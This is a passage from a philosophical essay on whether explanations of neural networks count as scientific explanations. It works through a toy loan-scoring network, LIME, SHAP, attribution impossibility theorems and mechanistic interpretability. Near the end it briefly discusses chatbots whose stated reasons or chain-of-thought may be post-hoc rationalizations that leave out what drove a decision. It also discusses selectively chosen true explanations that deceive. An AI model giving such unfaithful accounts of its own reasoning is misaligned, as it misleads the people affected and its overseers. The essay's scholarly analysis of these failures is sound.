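Whether someone can check a derivation from a model's weights depends on whether they have access to the weights. A has never seen the formula, and a researcher who queries a company's model over the internet sees only the answers, so neither can check the derivation. But the bank has the weights in a file, which its computer reads every time it scores an application. If a court ordered the bank to hand over the file, A's lawyers could read them too.

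Páez supports his claim with what machine learning textbooks call the identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its weights, and deep networks generally aren't. Even the loan model isn't, because the bank could halve the numbers inside the first neuron and double that neuron's contribution to the score without changing any applicant's score. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the two versions apart, but the bank can because it can read the weights directly.

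Even when a large network's weights are public, they raise another difficulty, because no human can follow a derivation with millions of terms. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that giving a user the complete model and its training data might amount to a complete explanation, but an incomprehensible one. Páez similarly says that even if we could see all the weights, it would be unclear how to interpret them in terms of the original inputs. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would understand the derivation, but not to doubt that it is true, and Erasmus and colleagues could accept them both.

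Páez also argued in 2019 that many opaque models are stochastic because developers use randomness in selecting data, in training and in evaluation. He concluded that even someone who examined the training set and all the weights couldn't trace a model's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it.

This conflates the question of why the bank ended up with a model that refuses A with the question of why this model, with these weights, refuses A. Chance may well belong in the answer to the first. Training usually starts from random weights and often takes the examples in random order, so if the bank trained its network again on the same data, it might get different weights and perhaps a model that approves A. But chance doesn't belong in the answer to the second, because the formula gives −1 every time. Páez seems to have come to accept this, since he writes in the later chapter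 that "the trained model does not behave stochastically". Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, he says there is no guarantee that a bank's model will make the same predictions from the same inputs.

Part of the confusion may come from methods such as LIME, which randomly sample variants of the input and can give a different explanation each time. This is a weakness of the method, since the model's output stays the same. A chatbot's output can vary, because chatbots usually choose each word at random. But the network computes the probability of each word, and the weights explain those probabilities as well as they explain A's score.

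### Statistical explanations

Chance doesn't rule out explanation. Hempel devised his second model, the inductive-statistical one, for events that laws make only probable, and it uses a statistical law in place of a universal one. For example, Erasmus and colleagues explain a patient's breast cancer by saying that she has a mutated BRCA1 gene and that the mutation raises the probability of the disease. Hempel, however, required the premises to make the event highly probable, not just more probable, so that someone who knew them would have expected it.

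Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's model to explain the mammogram network's accuracy. Details of the training procedure serve as the statistical laws and facts about the training images serve as the particular conditions, which together make a certain rate of accuracy probable. Páez objects that Hempel's model was for individual events, not rates of accuracy, and that nobody has said how details of a training procedure could be laws. He then tries the model on individual outputs. If a reliable classifier labels a picture "cat", one could say that the picture shows a cat and that the classifier very probably labels cats correctly. This only repeats that the classifier is reliable, and it would not explain why the classifier called a dog a cat.

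The loan model shows a further difficulty. Suppose that 95 of every 100 applicants with a debt of 3 have an income below 6, and that the model refuses those 95 and approves the other five. We might then explain A's refusal by saying that applicants who owe 3 have a 95% chance of refusal. But applicants who owe 3 and earn 6 or more have no chance of refusal. To avoid such conflicts, Salmon required the description of the case to include everything relevant to the probability. Adding A's income of 4 raises the probability to 100% and turns the explanation back into the deductive argument. When a model always gives the same output for the same input, a statistical explanation of one output is a deductive explanation with some premises missing.

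So the statistical model is of some use for explaining accuracy, which A didn't ask about, and of little use for explaining the refusal.

### Causes and mechanisms in a computation

The other two theories require explanations to cite causes, which would rule out the backward derivation. On Salmon's causal-mechanical model, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of causal processes and their interactions. A causal process carries a mark or its own structure continuously through space and time. A rolling ball is a causal process because a scratch on it travels with it, but the ball's shadow is not one. Processes interact when they meet and come away changed.

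Erasmus and colleagues count inputting the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between neurons as interactions. Páez replies that this is causal language used by analogy, because neurons pass each other numbers, which have no place in space or time, and the whole process is mathematical. He grants that the electronics involve real causes, but says there would be no way to match events in the chips with operations in the hidden layers. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses a different set of physical elements.

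Páez is right that the formula, as a piece of mathematics, doesn't cause A's refusal. But the bank runs its model on a computer, where an electrical pattern stands for A's debt, and changing that pattern changes the result. The patterns can also be matched to the numbers, because engineers built the machine that way. A programmer can stop the program halfway and read off the second neuron's output. The next run may use other parts of the memory, but that doesn't prevent us from describing how the model works. Physiologists can describe how a heart pumps even though it doesn't use exactly the same molecules for every beat.

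The new mechanist theory, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out in 2000, fits networks better. A mechanism consists of entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, and an explanation must describe the process from set-up conditions to end state without gaps. An explanation of protein synthesis, for example, identifies the ribosomes and messenger RNA, describes how they bind and move, and ends with the release of the finished protein. Erasmus and colleagues say that researchers can describe a network at several levels, down to the hardware, but that a mechanistic description may stop at the level a discipline treats as unproblematic, which for networks they would set at the neurons.

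The loan model's entities are then its two neurons, which subtract, compare with zero and pass on the result. The set-up conditions are an income of 4 and a debt of 3. Each neuron outputs 1, the last step combines the two outputs into the score, and the process ends when the computer compares the score with the pass mark. The explanation is complete, and the score can't explain the debt because the debt comes first.

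Páez rejects this theory for the same reason as Salmon's. Machamer and his co-authors pick out entities and activities by their physical properties and locations, and he says that in a network there is "no genuine mechanism to speak of". But if that were so, two accounts of the mechanism couldn't disagree about anything as long as they predicted the same scores, and they can. The bank could have built this network instead:

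score = 4 − 2 × debt + max(0, income − debt) − 2 × max(0, 2 − debt)

This network gives every applicant the same score as the original. Applicant A's score is 4 − 6 + 1 − 0 = −1. But here the second neuron measures how far debt falls short of 2, so it outputs zero for A, and the debt lowers the score through a direct connection. The explanation that a neuron detected A's excess debt is therefore true of the original network but not of this one. No number of test applications could show which network the bank has, but examining its neurons and connections would.

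Erasmus and colleagues left out Philip Kitcher's prominent unificationist model, on which science explains by giving a unified account of a range of different phenomena. Prasetya (2022) finds their strategy convincing but their conclusion hasty, and argues that neural networks are not explainable on Kitcher's account. One reason to think so is that a list of one network's weights doesn't help explain any other network. Erasmus and Tyler Brunet replied the same year, though Páez says their reply depends on the case for deductive explanations. Even if Prasetya is right, explanations of AI models can still be scientific without meeting Kitcher's standard. Investigators can explain why one bridge collapsed without unifying very much, and few people would deny that their explanation is scientific.

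Páez's broader objection is that the original four theories all explain particular facts or events. They may suit A's question, but they don't show how to explain a whole model to a regulator. He compares this task to explaining a law of nature, and Hempel and Paul Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they couldn't account for explanations of that kind. The objection is weaker against the new mechanists, because a description of how the two neurons work covers every applicant.

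### What current methods deliver

The explanations discussed so far come from the network's own weights and parts, whereas XAI methods mostly produce heat maps, lists of important inputs or simpler formulas. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) argues that these are closer to scientific models than to explanations. Scientists use approximate models that are accurate enough within a limited range. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering, but GPS satellites would be too inaccurate without corrections from relativity. Engineers can use such a model safely because they know where it becomes too inaccurate.

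Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the real system, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. LIME's formula near A was income − 3 × debt + 4. It gives the correct score for applicants who owe at least 2 and earn at least as much as they owe, but for someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, it gives 6 when the true score is 4. We can work out where the formula holds for the loan model, but with a large network most of the range would be unchecked. If the bank gives A the formula without saying where it applies, A will expect each unit of debt paid off to raise the score by 3. The first unit does, but the next raises it by only 1.

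A user who knows the limits of an approximate model can use its formula to answer her own what-if questions, which is better than getting an explanation of one decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues call such models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. But they think most people affected by a decision need explanations that are selective, that contrast what happened with what might have happened, and that allow a dialogue instead. There is a separate dispute over whether an approximation that is false in places can itself count as an explanation.

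They also say that people who ask for explanations in AI aren't asking for full scientific explanations, because they want to know about a particular decision or model and don't need general laws. This is a weak reason for putting the two in different categories, because science explains particular events too, as the steel ball shows. Even Páez says that most theories of scientific explanation are about particular facts.

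Durán reaches a harsher verdict in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021). He stays neutral between theories of explanation and requires only the structure they share: an explanans, an explanandum and an explanatory relation between them. He argues that researchers have long mistaken classifications for explanations. According to Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Durán's main complaint about post-hoc methods is that they put a second system between the user and the network. An explanation drawn from the second system applies to the network only if the two are formally connected, for example by a similarity of structure, and nobody says what that connection is. Durán compares the results to explaining the apparent backward motion of the planets with Ptolemy's Earth-centred model.

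Knoks and Raleigh agree with him about methods that ignore a network's insides, and add that requiring a similarity isn't enough, because almost any two systems are similar in some way. This complaint applies to LIME's formula and to the rule "refuse anyone who owes more than 2", which gets many decisions right without having anything to do with how the network works. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual such as "with a debt of 2, A would have passed", which involves no second system, since the bank only has to run its own model again with a different debt.

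Durán also distinguishes the structure of an explanation from the act of giving one to somebody, which undermines another of Páez's 2019 arguments. Páez noted that novices in science are supposed to become experts and master the best explanations, while nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses an opaque model to become a computer scientist. He took this as a reason to turn from explanation to understanding. But if Durán is right, an explanation stays the same even when different audiences need different information. For example, the explanation of eclipses is still scientific when astronomers have to adapt what they say for children.

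### Circuits as mechanisms

Durán's complaint should apply least to mechanistic interpretability, because its researchers study the network itself. It still applies in part, because when individual neurons are hard to interpret, researchers often train a second network to split up the activity into more readable parts, and then they have to show that the parts belong to the original. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the field as a search for mechanistic explanations and compares it to neuroscience. The comparison has limits, since brains evolved and engineers designed networks, but researchers in both fields change something inside the system to see what it does, rather than only recording inputs and outputs.

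Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that AI researchers need this approach because the usual ones divide a system up and never show how it works as a whole. They recommend the strategies biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together. They call the result functional understanding, by which they mean knowing what the parts do for the whole, rather than just knowing what the whole is for, such as that an alarm clock wakes people.

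Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include the scientific standard in their definition of the field. Its explanations must be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give causes and mechanisms, and be open to refutation. They also hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. If so, an explanation's faithfulness is well defined, because there is something in the network for it to match. The hypothesis may not be equally true of every network. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), connects these implicit explanations with learning to generalize, which suggests that a network that only memorized its training examples would contain less to extract.

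We can easily test a mechanism in the loan model by switching off a neuron, so that it outputs zero. Switching off the second neuron raises A's score from −1 to 1, and the bank approves the loan. Switching off only the first neuron lowers the score to −2, and the bank still refuses. So the second neuron seems to be the whole circuit behind the refusal.

Instead of setting a neuron's output to zero, researchers can replace it with a typical output. For the average applicant, with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, the first neuron outputs 4 and the second outputs zero. If we give A's first neuron the average applicant's output of 4, the score becomes 2 and A passes. Both neurons now matter to the refusal, so comparing A with the average applicant has doubled the size of the circuit, even though the network, the applicant and the decision are the same.

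Mattioli and colleagues write that explanations of AI decisions are "almost never unique", and the example supports this, even for someone who can see every weight. The two circuits don't contradict each other. One shows what would have happened if the neuron had detected no surplus, and the other shows what would have happened if it had detected an average one. Both explanations are true, and both belong in what Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus of the refusal. Researchers who report a circuit without saying what they replaced the outputs with leave out part of the explanation.

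The requirement to leave no gaps is harder to meet. We can list everything that happens in the loan model, but a readable circuit in a network with millions of weights has to leave out most of the network. Researchers must then show that what they left out makes little difference to the behaviour they want to explain. The full list of weights has no gaps, but it is about as bad as a true explanation can be by the standard of *Evaluating Explanations*, which holds that good explanations compress what we observe by exploiting its regularities.

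Suppose the bank's large network refuses A, and its engineers find a few dozen neurons that account for nearly the whole score. The other neurons contribute almost nothing, whichever replacement values the engineers try. The engineers would then have an account of the refusal that runs from causes to effect, that they had tested on the network itself, and that a person could read. Páez could still object that neurons in a computer aren't physical enough for Machamer and his co-authors, but he could no longer say that nobody had access to the truth. If the refusal depends a little on nearly every weight, the engineers can still derive the refusal, but they won't find a circuit short enough to read.

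## Whether a simplified explanation of a model can be true enough

If a network's refusal depends a little on nearly every weight, any explanation short enough to read has to omit or distort something, so it will be false somewhere. Páez gives this as his first reason why XAI research should aim at understanding instead of explanation. He argues that a scientific explanation must be true, because otherwise we would have to say that the phlogiston theory explained combustion. XAI methods produce accounts that aren't entirely faithful to the model, and perhaps can't be (partly, he thinks, because nobody has access to its inner workings). Understanding doesn't require complete truth, since people understand many things through maps and models that are false in places.

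This works only if explanations must be true but understanding can rest on something false. Páez knows that most epistemologists reject the second claim about understanding why a particular event happened. On their view, someone who wrongly blames a house fire on an arsonist doesn't understand why the house burned. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but we would hardly say that the engineer can't understand why the bridge fell. His second example is an economist who accounts for a sudden rise in inflation with a model that can't be literally true.

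The examples support Páez's case about understanding but weaken his claim about explanation. He writes that the economist "successfully explains" the rise in inflation. If she does, then scientific explanations can rest on false assumptions, and a simplified account of a network is no worse for doing the same. If explanations must be strictly true, then much of science fails to explain anything, and AI is not a special case.

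Páez could say that the economist's falsehoods are harmless and those of XAI methods are not. He would then need a way to tell harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, and we would have to ask whether that test gives different results for explanation and for understanding.

### One formula and four standards of truth

LIME's formula near applicant A was income − 3 × debt + 4. The loan model reduces to this formula if one deletes both cut-offs, the steps that replace a negative number with zero. Here is how the formula performs for A, the average applicant, and two new applicants, B and C.

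| Applicant | Income | Debt | Model | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −1, refuse | −1, refuse |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 4, approve | 6, approve |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0, refuse | 2, approve |
| C | 1 | 3 | −2, refuse | −4, refuse |

The formula is off by 2 for everyone in the table except A, but only B gets the wrong decision. B owes 1 less than the threshold for the penalty, and because the formula has no cut-off, it turns the penalty into a bonus of 2 points.

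Someone who insists on strict truth will reject the formula as a general account of how the bank scores applicants, but can accept it if the bank states the range where it holds: "For anyone who owes at least 2 and earns at least as much as they owe, the score is income − 3 × debt + 4." That statement is literally true, and A's refusal follows from it. If the bank leaves the range out, readers have to guess it, and B will apply for a loan expecting a score of 2. Páez also wants simplified models to come with a full statement of their limitations.

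Khalifa requires no more than approximate truth. Whether an explanation is close enough to the truth depends on the question being asked as well as the size of the error. The formula misses by the same amount for B and C, yet it accounts for C's refusal and wrongly predicts that B will be approved. Even getting the decision right isn't enough, because the formula implies that C would gain a point by earning 1 more, when the raise would not change C's score.

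Strevens doesn't think we should read idealized models literally. When physicists explain Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, they use a model whose molecules exert no long-range forces on one another, although real molecules do. On Strevens's interpretation, the physicists are claiming that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds, which is true. He calls a model's content under the proper interpretation its explanatory content, and he counts the model as correct if that content is true. Sometimes the interpretation only adds a condition, so that "all Fs are G" means "in conditions C, all Fs are G", and the explainer's intentions help determine the conditions.

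Leaving the cut-offs out of the loan formula then amounts to claiming that they make no difference to the score. That is true of A, whose surplus and excess debt are both positive. It is false of B, because only the cut-off on excess debt keeps B from getting the bonus, and of C, whose income is below the debt. The simplified formula therefore correctly explains A's score but not B's or C's, even though it gets C's decision right.

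The philosopher Catherine Elgin doesn't think falsehoods need this kind of translation. She calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that science could not do without them. In a passage that Páez quotes, she says a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases we don't care about. Whether it is true enough therefore depends on what we want it for. The formula is true enough for a loan officer who advises people like A. It isn't for a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people with low incomes and small debts. (Páez also mentions moderate factivists, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, who require only the central propositions to be true, but then we have to decide which those are.)

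An explanation can be useful to somebody and still fail Elgin's standard, which allows only irrelevant departures from the truth. Strevens discusses creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every step of this explanation, and it may serve their purposes very well, but they don't understand how the canyon formed. Elgin can agree, because their explanation depends on a flood that never happened.

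For the loan formula, Strevens's "in conditions C" and Elgin's "cases we don't care about" serve nearly the same purpose. They differ more clearly when nobody can state the conditions. Suppose engineers find that a formula matches a large network for 95 of every 100 applications they try, and see no pattern in the failures. Someone who wants strict truth can assert only the 95% figure. Strevens could interpret the formula as a claim about almost all applicants, and Elgin could call it true enough for any purpose that tolerates some mistakes. But none of them should let the bank tell an applicant that the formula explains the refusal before checking that applicant's case.

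### Idealization or rationalization

Some critics think that post-hoc explanations only rationalize. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these methods produce reasons after the fact that need not be the actual ones. They called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

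1. The explaining model computes a different function from the opaque model.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so that it sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. He even thinks unfaithfulness is unavoidable, because a simple model that matched the opaque one perfectly could replace it. He rejects the third premise because the ideal gas law has both faults, yet students still learn something about gases from it.

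He thinks LIME's distortions have three benefits that scientists also get from idealizations. The most obvious is simplicity, since anyone can work out a linear formula with pen and paper.

A simplification can also do what other philosophers have called flagging, where a scientist sets something to zero to signal that it makes no difference. Fleisher's example is a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow visible, which revealed that the classifier had learned to recognize the background.

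The third benefit is focus, and here the omitted factors do make a difference. Biologists use a model to explain how vampire bats could have evolved the habit of sharing blood with bats that have failed to feed. In the model, bats meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see the effect of returning favours. LIME similarly leaves out large changes to the input to show which small changes matter. Fleisher thinks this suits applicants, who are more likely to be able to make small changes.

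But it doesn't suit C. Near C, LIME's formula would be 4 − 2 × debt, so income would have no effect. This is exact for anyone who owes at least 2 and earns no more than they owe, and it correctly implies that a small raise wouldn't help C. However, the bank refuses everyone in that range, so the formula holds only for changes that wouldn't get C approved. If C cut their debt to 1½, the formula would predict approval, but the model would still refuse. The formula also wouldn't show C that an income of 6 would be enough.

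Fleisher's argument shows that a method can distort a model and still help people understand it, so the third premise is false as a general principle. But it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is an idealization. Physicists who ignore the forces between molecules know roughly when doing so would lead to serious errors. When LIME gives a feature no weight, that is only a result of the fit, and possibly nobody has checked how far it holds. Fleisher admits that XAI methods often disagree with one another, that some fail under deliberate manipulation, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He thinks we should judge them as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. If he is right, AI researchers have an advantage over the biologists, since they can run a network on as many new cases as they like.

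*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) offers a framework for judging whether an individual method's limitations and distortions can be part of a successful idealization or amount to a deceptive explanation. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and she uses this point to answer the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants to stop using opaque models in high-stakes cases because explanations of them "must be wrong". But Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are subject to idealization failure, and she suggests remedies. Fleisher claimed only that these methods could succeed, so both may be right.

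Counterfactual explanations can mislead even when the bank gets them by running its own model. It is true that A would have been approved with a debt of 2, but A may conclude that the debt was the only obstacle, when an income of 6 would also have been enough. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, notes that explanations can mislead by being incomplete or by concealing their limitations, and distinguishes unintentional deception from deliberate deception. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing how it treats low earners could send only true letters and always pick the counterfactual about debt.

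Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that good practice in explainable AI can make this problem worse. People tend to trust explanations too much and to over-rely on systems that seem transparent, which makes them vulnerable to any output that follows the field's advice on explanation. The researchers demonstrate the problem in a user study. So whether an explanation is literally true doesn't determine whether it deceives.

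### Different models with the same explanation

SHAP explained A's refusal by assigning −1 to income and −4 to debt, compared with the average applicant. It calculates these numbers from the model's scores for only four applicants, who combine an income of 5 or 4 with a debt of 1 or 3. The score is 4 for the average applicant, 3 if only the income is changed to A's, 0 if only the debt is changed to A's, and −1 for A.

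Suppose a rival bank uses a strange model that subtracts 5 from income and adds a number that depends on debt. The number is 4 for a debt of 1, drops steadily to −1 at a debt of 2, and then rises by 1 for each further unit. This model gives the same four scores, so SHAP gives the same explanation. At the original bank, A could get the loan by reducing the debt to 2. At the rival bank, that would lower A's score from −1 to −2, but increasing the debt to 5 would raise it to 1 and get the loan approved. Nobody could tell from the SHAP values which bank A was dealing with.

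Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

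The proof makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way near the case and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this for behaviour that is itself piecewise linear.

Given these assumptions, choose any attribution for a feature and any behaviour of the model near the case as that feature changes. Some model in the class has both. Suppose A has a rule for deciding, from the attributions alone, whether more debt would raise or lower the score. There will be a model of each kind with the same attributions, so the rule has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one. The theorem puts this in terms of the rule's worst-case success rates:

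success rate when debt raises the score + success rate when debt lowers it ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can promise to do better than that.

Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages, since real networks may rarely be as contrived as the rival bank's. They take the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2, and draw a at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the model's slope more than a quarter of the time.

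They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time, by up to a tenth of its range, and recorded the network's actual outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether someone should raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and two methods based on the network's slope could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

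The theorems still allow reliable explanations in several cases. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. For very small changes, the slope of the model is a reliable guide. It would distinguish the two banks, since one more unit of debt lowers A's score by 3 at the original bank and raises it by 1 at the rival. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. A bank can find out A's score at a debt of 2 by running the model with that input.

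They also don't show that SHAP values are false. Under SHAP's rule for dividing the difference, debt does account for 4 of the 5 points that separate A from the average applicant. People go wrong when they take this to show what A should change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values, the numbers SHAP computes, to assess the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. When a criterion's values were near zero, the researchers concluded that it had no effect on the patient survival results, which doesn't follow. So besides its range, an explanation needs to state which question it answers.

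### Checking explanations against one another

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that researchers usually lack a definitive standard for judging whether an explanation is correct, so they should check whether explanations are robust. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Once it does, researchers can check whether several methods with the same goal agree. If methods prone to different errors give the same explanation, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

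Popular methods often fail these checks. In one experiment that Schuster and Boge cite, most kinds of saliency map looked very similar whether the researchers had trained the network or given it random weights. In another, adding a constant to the input changed the maps but not the network's prediction. Other studies found that SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

SHAP fails in this way for the two banks, because it gives the same explanation of A's refusal for two very different models. The difference between LIME's −3 and SHAP's −4 for A's debt isn't a failure of this kind.

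Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and that their study is purely conceptual. They may be too pessimistic about the lack of a standard for the right explanation. If an explanation implies what would happen at a debt of 2, we can easily check it by running the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues did. Schuster and Boge's criteria could also penalize an accurate method. They require a method to explain similar models similarly, and Schuster and Boge suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs. The loan model and its rewritten version give every applicant the same score but compute it differently, so a method that described both circuits correctly would fail this requirement.

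Retraining raises a related difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together in the data. Its proof, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, relies on the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can depend on different features.

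Suppose that in the bank's records, income and debt are so closely correlated that either predicts repayment about equally well. One training run might produce a network that depends mostly on income, and another a network that depends mostly on debt. A faithful ranking of the features would have to differ between the two networks, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the networks unless it leaves income and debt unranked.

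This instability is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking to hold for every network the bank might have trained. But the bank used one particular network to refuse A, and a ranking can be faithful to that network. A may even learn from the instability that the reason for the refusal was partly an accident of training.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for "bounded factivity", the view that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge if they are presented as approximations and researchers test them rigorously. These conditions are close to requiring a stated range.

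Oh also reports a reason why short, exact explanations may be out of reach for large networks. Recent proofs show that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known general method stays efficient as models grow. A particular decision, such as A's, may still have a short, exact explanation, but the bank can't count on finding one for every refusal. It may have to settle for a formula that it has tested on many applicants and knows is wrong for some.

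### When the model gives its own reasons

Some AI systems explain their decisions in ordinary sentences. Páez thinks these explanations come closer than any other XAI output to the causal explanations of science and everyday life, but are not factive, however plausible they sound. He quotes Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who in 2018 openly described such explanations as rationalizations and compared them to the plausible reasons people make up on the spot when they don't fully know why they did something.

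The same doubt arises for language models that write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The model produces this text word by word, just as it produces the answer, even though the text may look like a record of how the model reached that answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues titled *Chain-of-thought is not explainability*.

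Suppose the bank lets a chatbot decide on loans, and the chatbot writes that it refused A because a debt of 3 was too high. The bank can submit the same application with a debt of 2. If the chatbot still refuses, A's debt of 3 wasn't what prevented the loan. If it approves, the bank has some evidence for the stated reason, but that reason might still be incomplete.

For instance, A's file might contain a branch manager's note that A seems unreliable. If removing the note turns most refusals into approvals, and the chatbot never mentions the note, its explanation left out something that made a difference. The bank would have to repeat each test many times, because a chatbot's answers can vary between runs.

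We would use the same tests on LIME's formula. A sentence about debt can be true enough in Strevens's sense if the factors it leaves out don't matter to the case. But readers can't tell from a fluent sentence what it leaves out, whereas anyone can at least try B's numbers in a formula.

### Whether truth separates explanation from understanding

Páez needs a case in which a simplified account is too false to explain a decision but true enough to let somebody understand it. LIME's formula isn't such a case for A, B or C. For A, its omissions are harmless, so it explains the refusal, and A can use it to work out what paying off one unit of debt would do. For B, it wrongly predicts approval, and anyone who relied on it would misunderstand B's refusal as badly as they would misexplain it. C looks most like the case Páez needs because the formula gets the decision right, but a loan officer who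 concludes from it that a small raise would improve C's score is mistaken about why C scored −2. We have no more reason to say that she understands the score than that she has an explanation of it.

Páez could answer that Elgin's felicitous falsehoods contribute to understanding without being translated into truths. But his own favourite examples seem to have true content. A subway map distorts distances, yet Páez says it must include the correct lines, stations and intersections to be useful at all. Those features make a difference to which trains a passenger should take. He also requires simplified models to be objective, as faithful as possible and open about their limits. An account that meets these requirements will usually also be correct by Strevens's standard, and if it is, it explains.

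So the truth test mainly separates good explanations from bad ones. Páez can separate explanation from understanding, but the separation comes from holding explanation to strict truth and understanding to Elgin's standard. Under those two standards, scientific explanations that use idealized models would also give understanding without counting as explanations. Khalifa's thesis therefore survives the objection from truth, as long as a "correct" explanation may contain harmless idealizations.

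That is little help to a bank with a large network. If its engineers don't know where their surrogate is accurate, or are mistaken about which question their attributions answer, the thesis implies that they don't understand the refusals until they find out.

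## Whether receiving an explanation is enough to understand

Even if the bank's explanation of A's refusal is true and the bank has stated exactly where it applies, somebody could read it and still not understand the refusal. Páez's two remaining reasons for turning from explanation to understanding concern the people who receive explanations. Researchers have also tested in experiments what such people can do with the explanations they get.

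### Two trainees and one derivation

Imagine that the bank trains two new employees, Mara and Theo, by giving them the four-line derivation of A's refusal, which runs from the formula to the score of −1. Both of them believe it, and both have good reason to, since they got it from the engineers who built the model. Mara has learned the lines by heart but can only recite them. Theo can apply the formula to other people. Their manager asks them about three new applicants:

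| Income | Debt | Surplus | Penalty | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | approve |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | refuse |

Theo gets all three right and can say why the bank turns down the applicant with the largest surplus. Mara has no idea. Does she understand why the bank refused A?

Khalifa would say that Theo simply knows more explanations than Mara, as he said of the students in Newman's story about the aircraft wing. Theo knows why each of the three applicants got their decision and how A's result would have changed with a higher income or a lower debt. Mara knows one explanation of one refusal. On Khalifa's 2017 scale, she understands the refusal minimally and Theo understands it better.

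Strevens would say that Mara knows the explanation without grasping it. He gives the example of people for whom "H2O" is only a symbol for some molecule. He thinks they can know facts about H2O but aren't well enough acquainted with those facts to understand the chemistry of water. If "max" is only a mark on the page to Mara, she is in the same position. She may instead know what every line means but not see how the lines lead to the refusal.

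Giving Mara more explanations wouldn't solve the problem, just as more sentences wouldn't help Newman's daughter. Even if Mara memorizes derivations for all three new applicants, she will be stuck again when the manager asks about someone with an income of 9 and a debt of 4. Theo works out a surplus of 5 and a penalty of 4, and says the applicant narrowly passes.

Khalifa could reply that Theo already knew why this applicant would pass. But Theo had never thought about such an applicant, so he "knew" why only in the sense that he could work it out. If that counts as knowing an explanation, the number of explanations a person knows depends on her abilities. Khalifa can accept that, but he then faces the same problem with Mara as with Newman's daughter, who also learned her explanation on trust.

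Mara is a harder case for Khalifa than someone who can only repeat that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. De Regt, whom Páez quotes, says that to understand the warming, that person would need a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Khalifa can agree, because such a model is a further explanation. But Mara's derivation already contains the whole model.

An experiment could help here. Researchers would teach people an explanation, check that they know it by asking them to restate it and pick out faulty versions, and then give them new cases. If everyone who passes the check can also handle the new cases, Khalifa and Strevens disagree about little that matters in practice. If many people pass but then fail on the new cases, there are real people like Mara, and XAI researchers need to know what the people who succeed have that the others lack. Even that result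 wouldn't settle whether we should say that Mara understands the refusal a little or not at all.

### Customers, doctors and scientists

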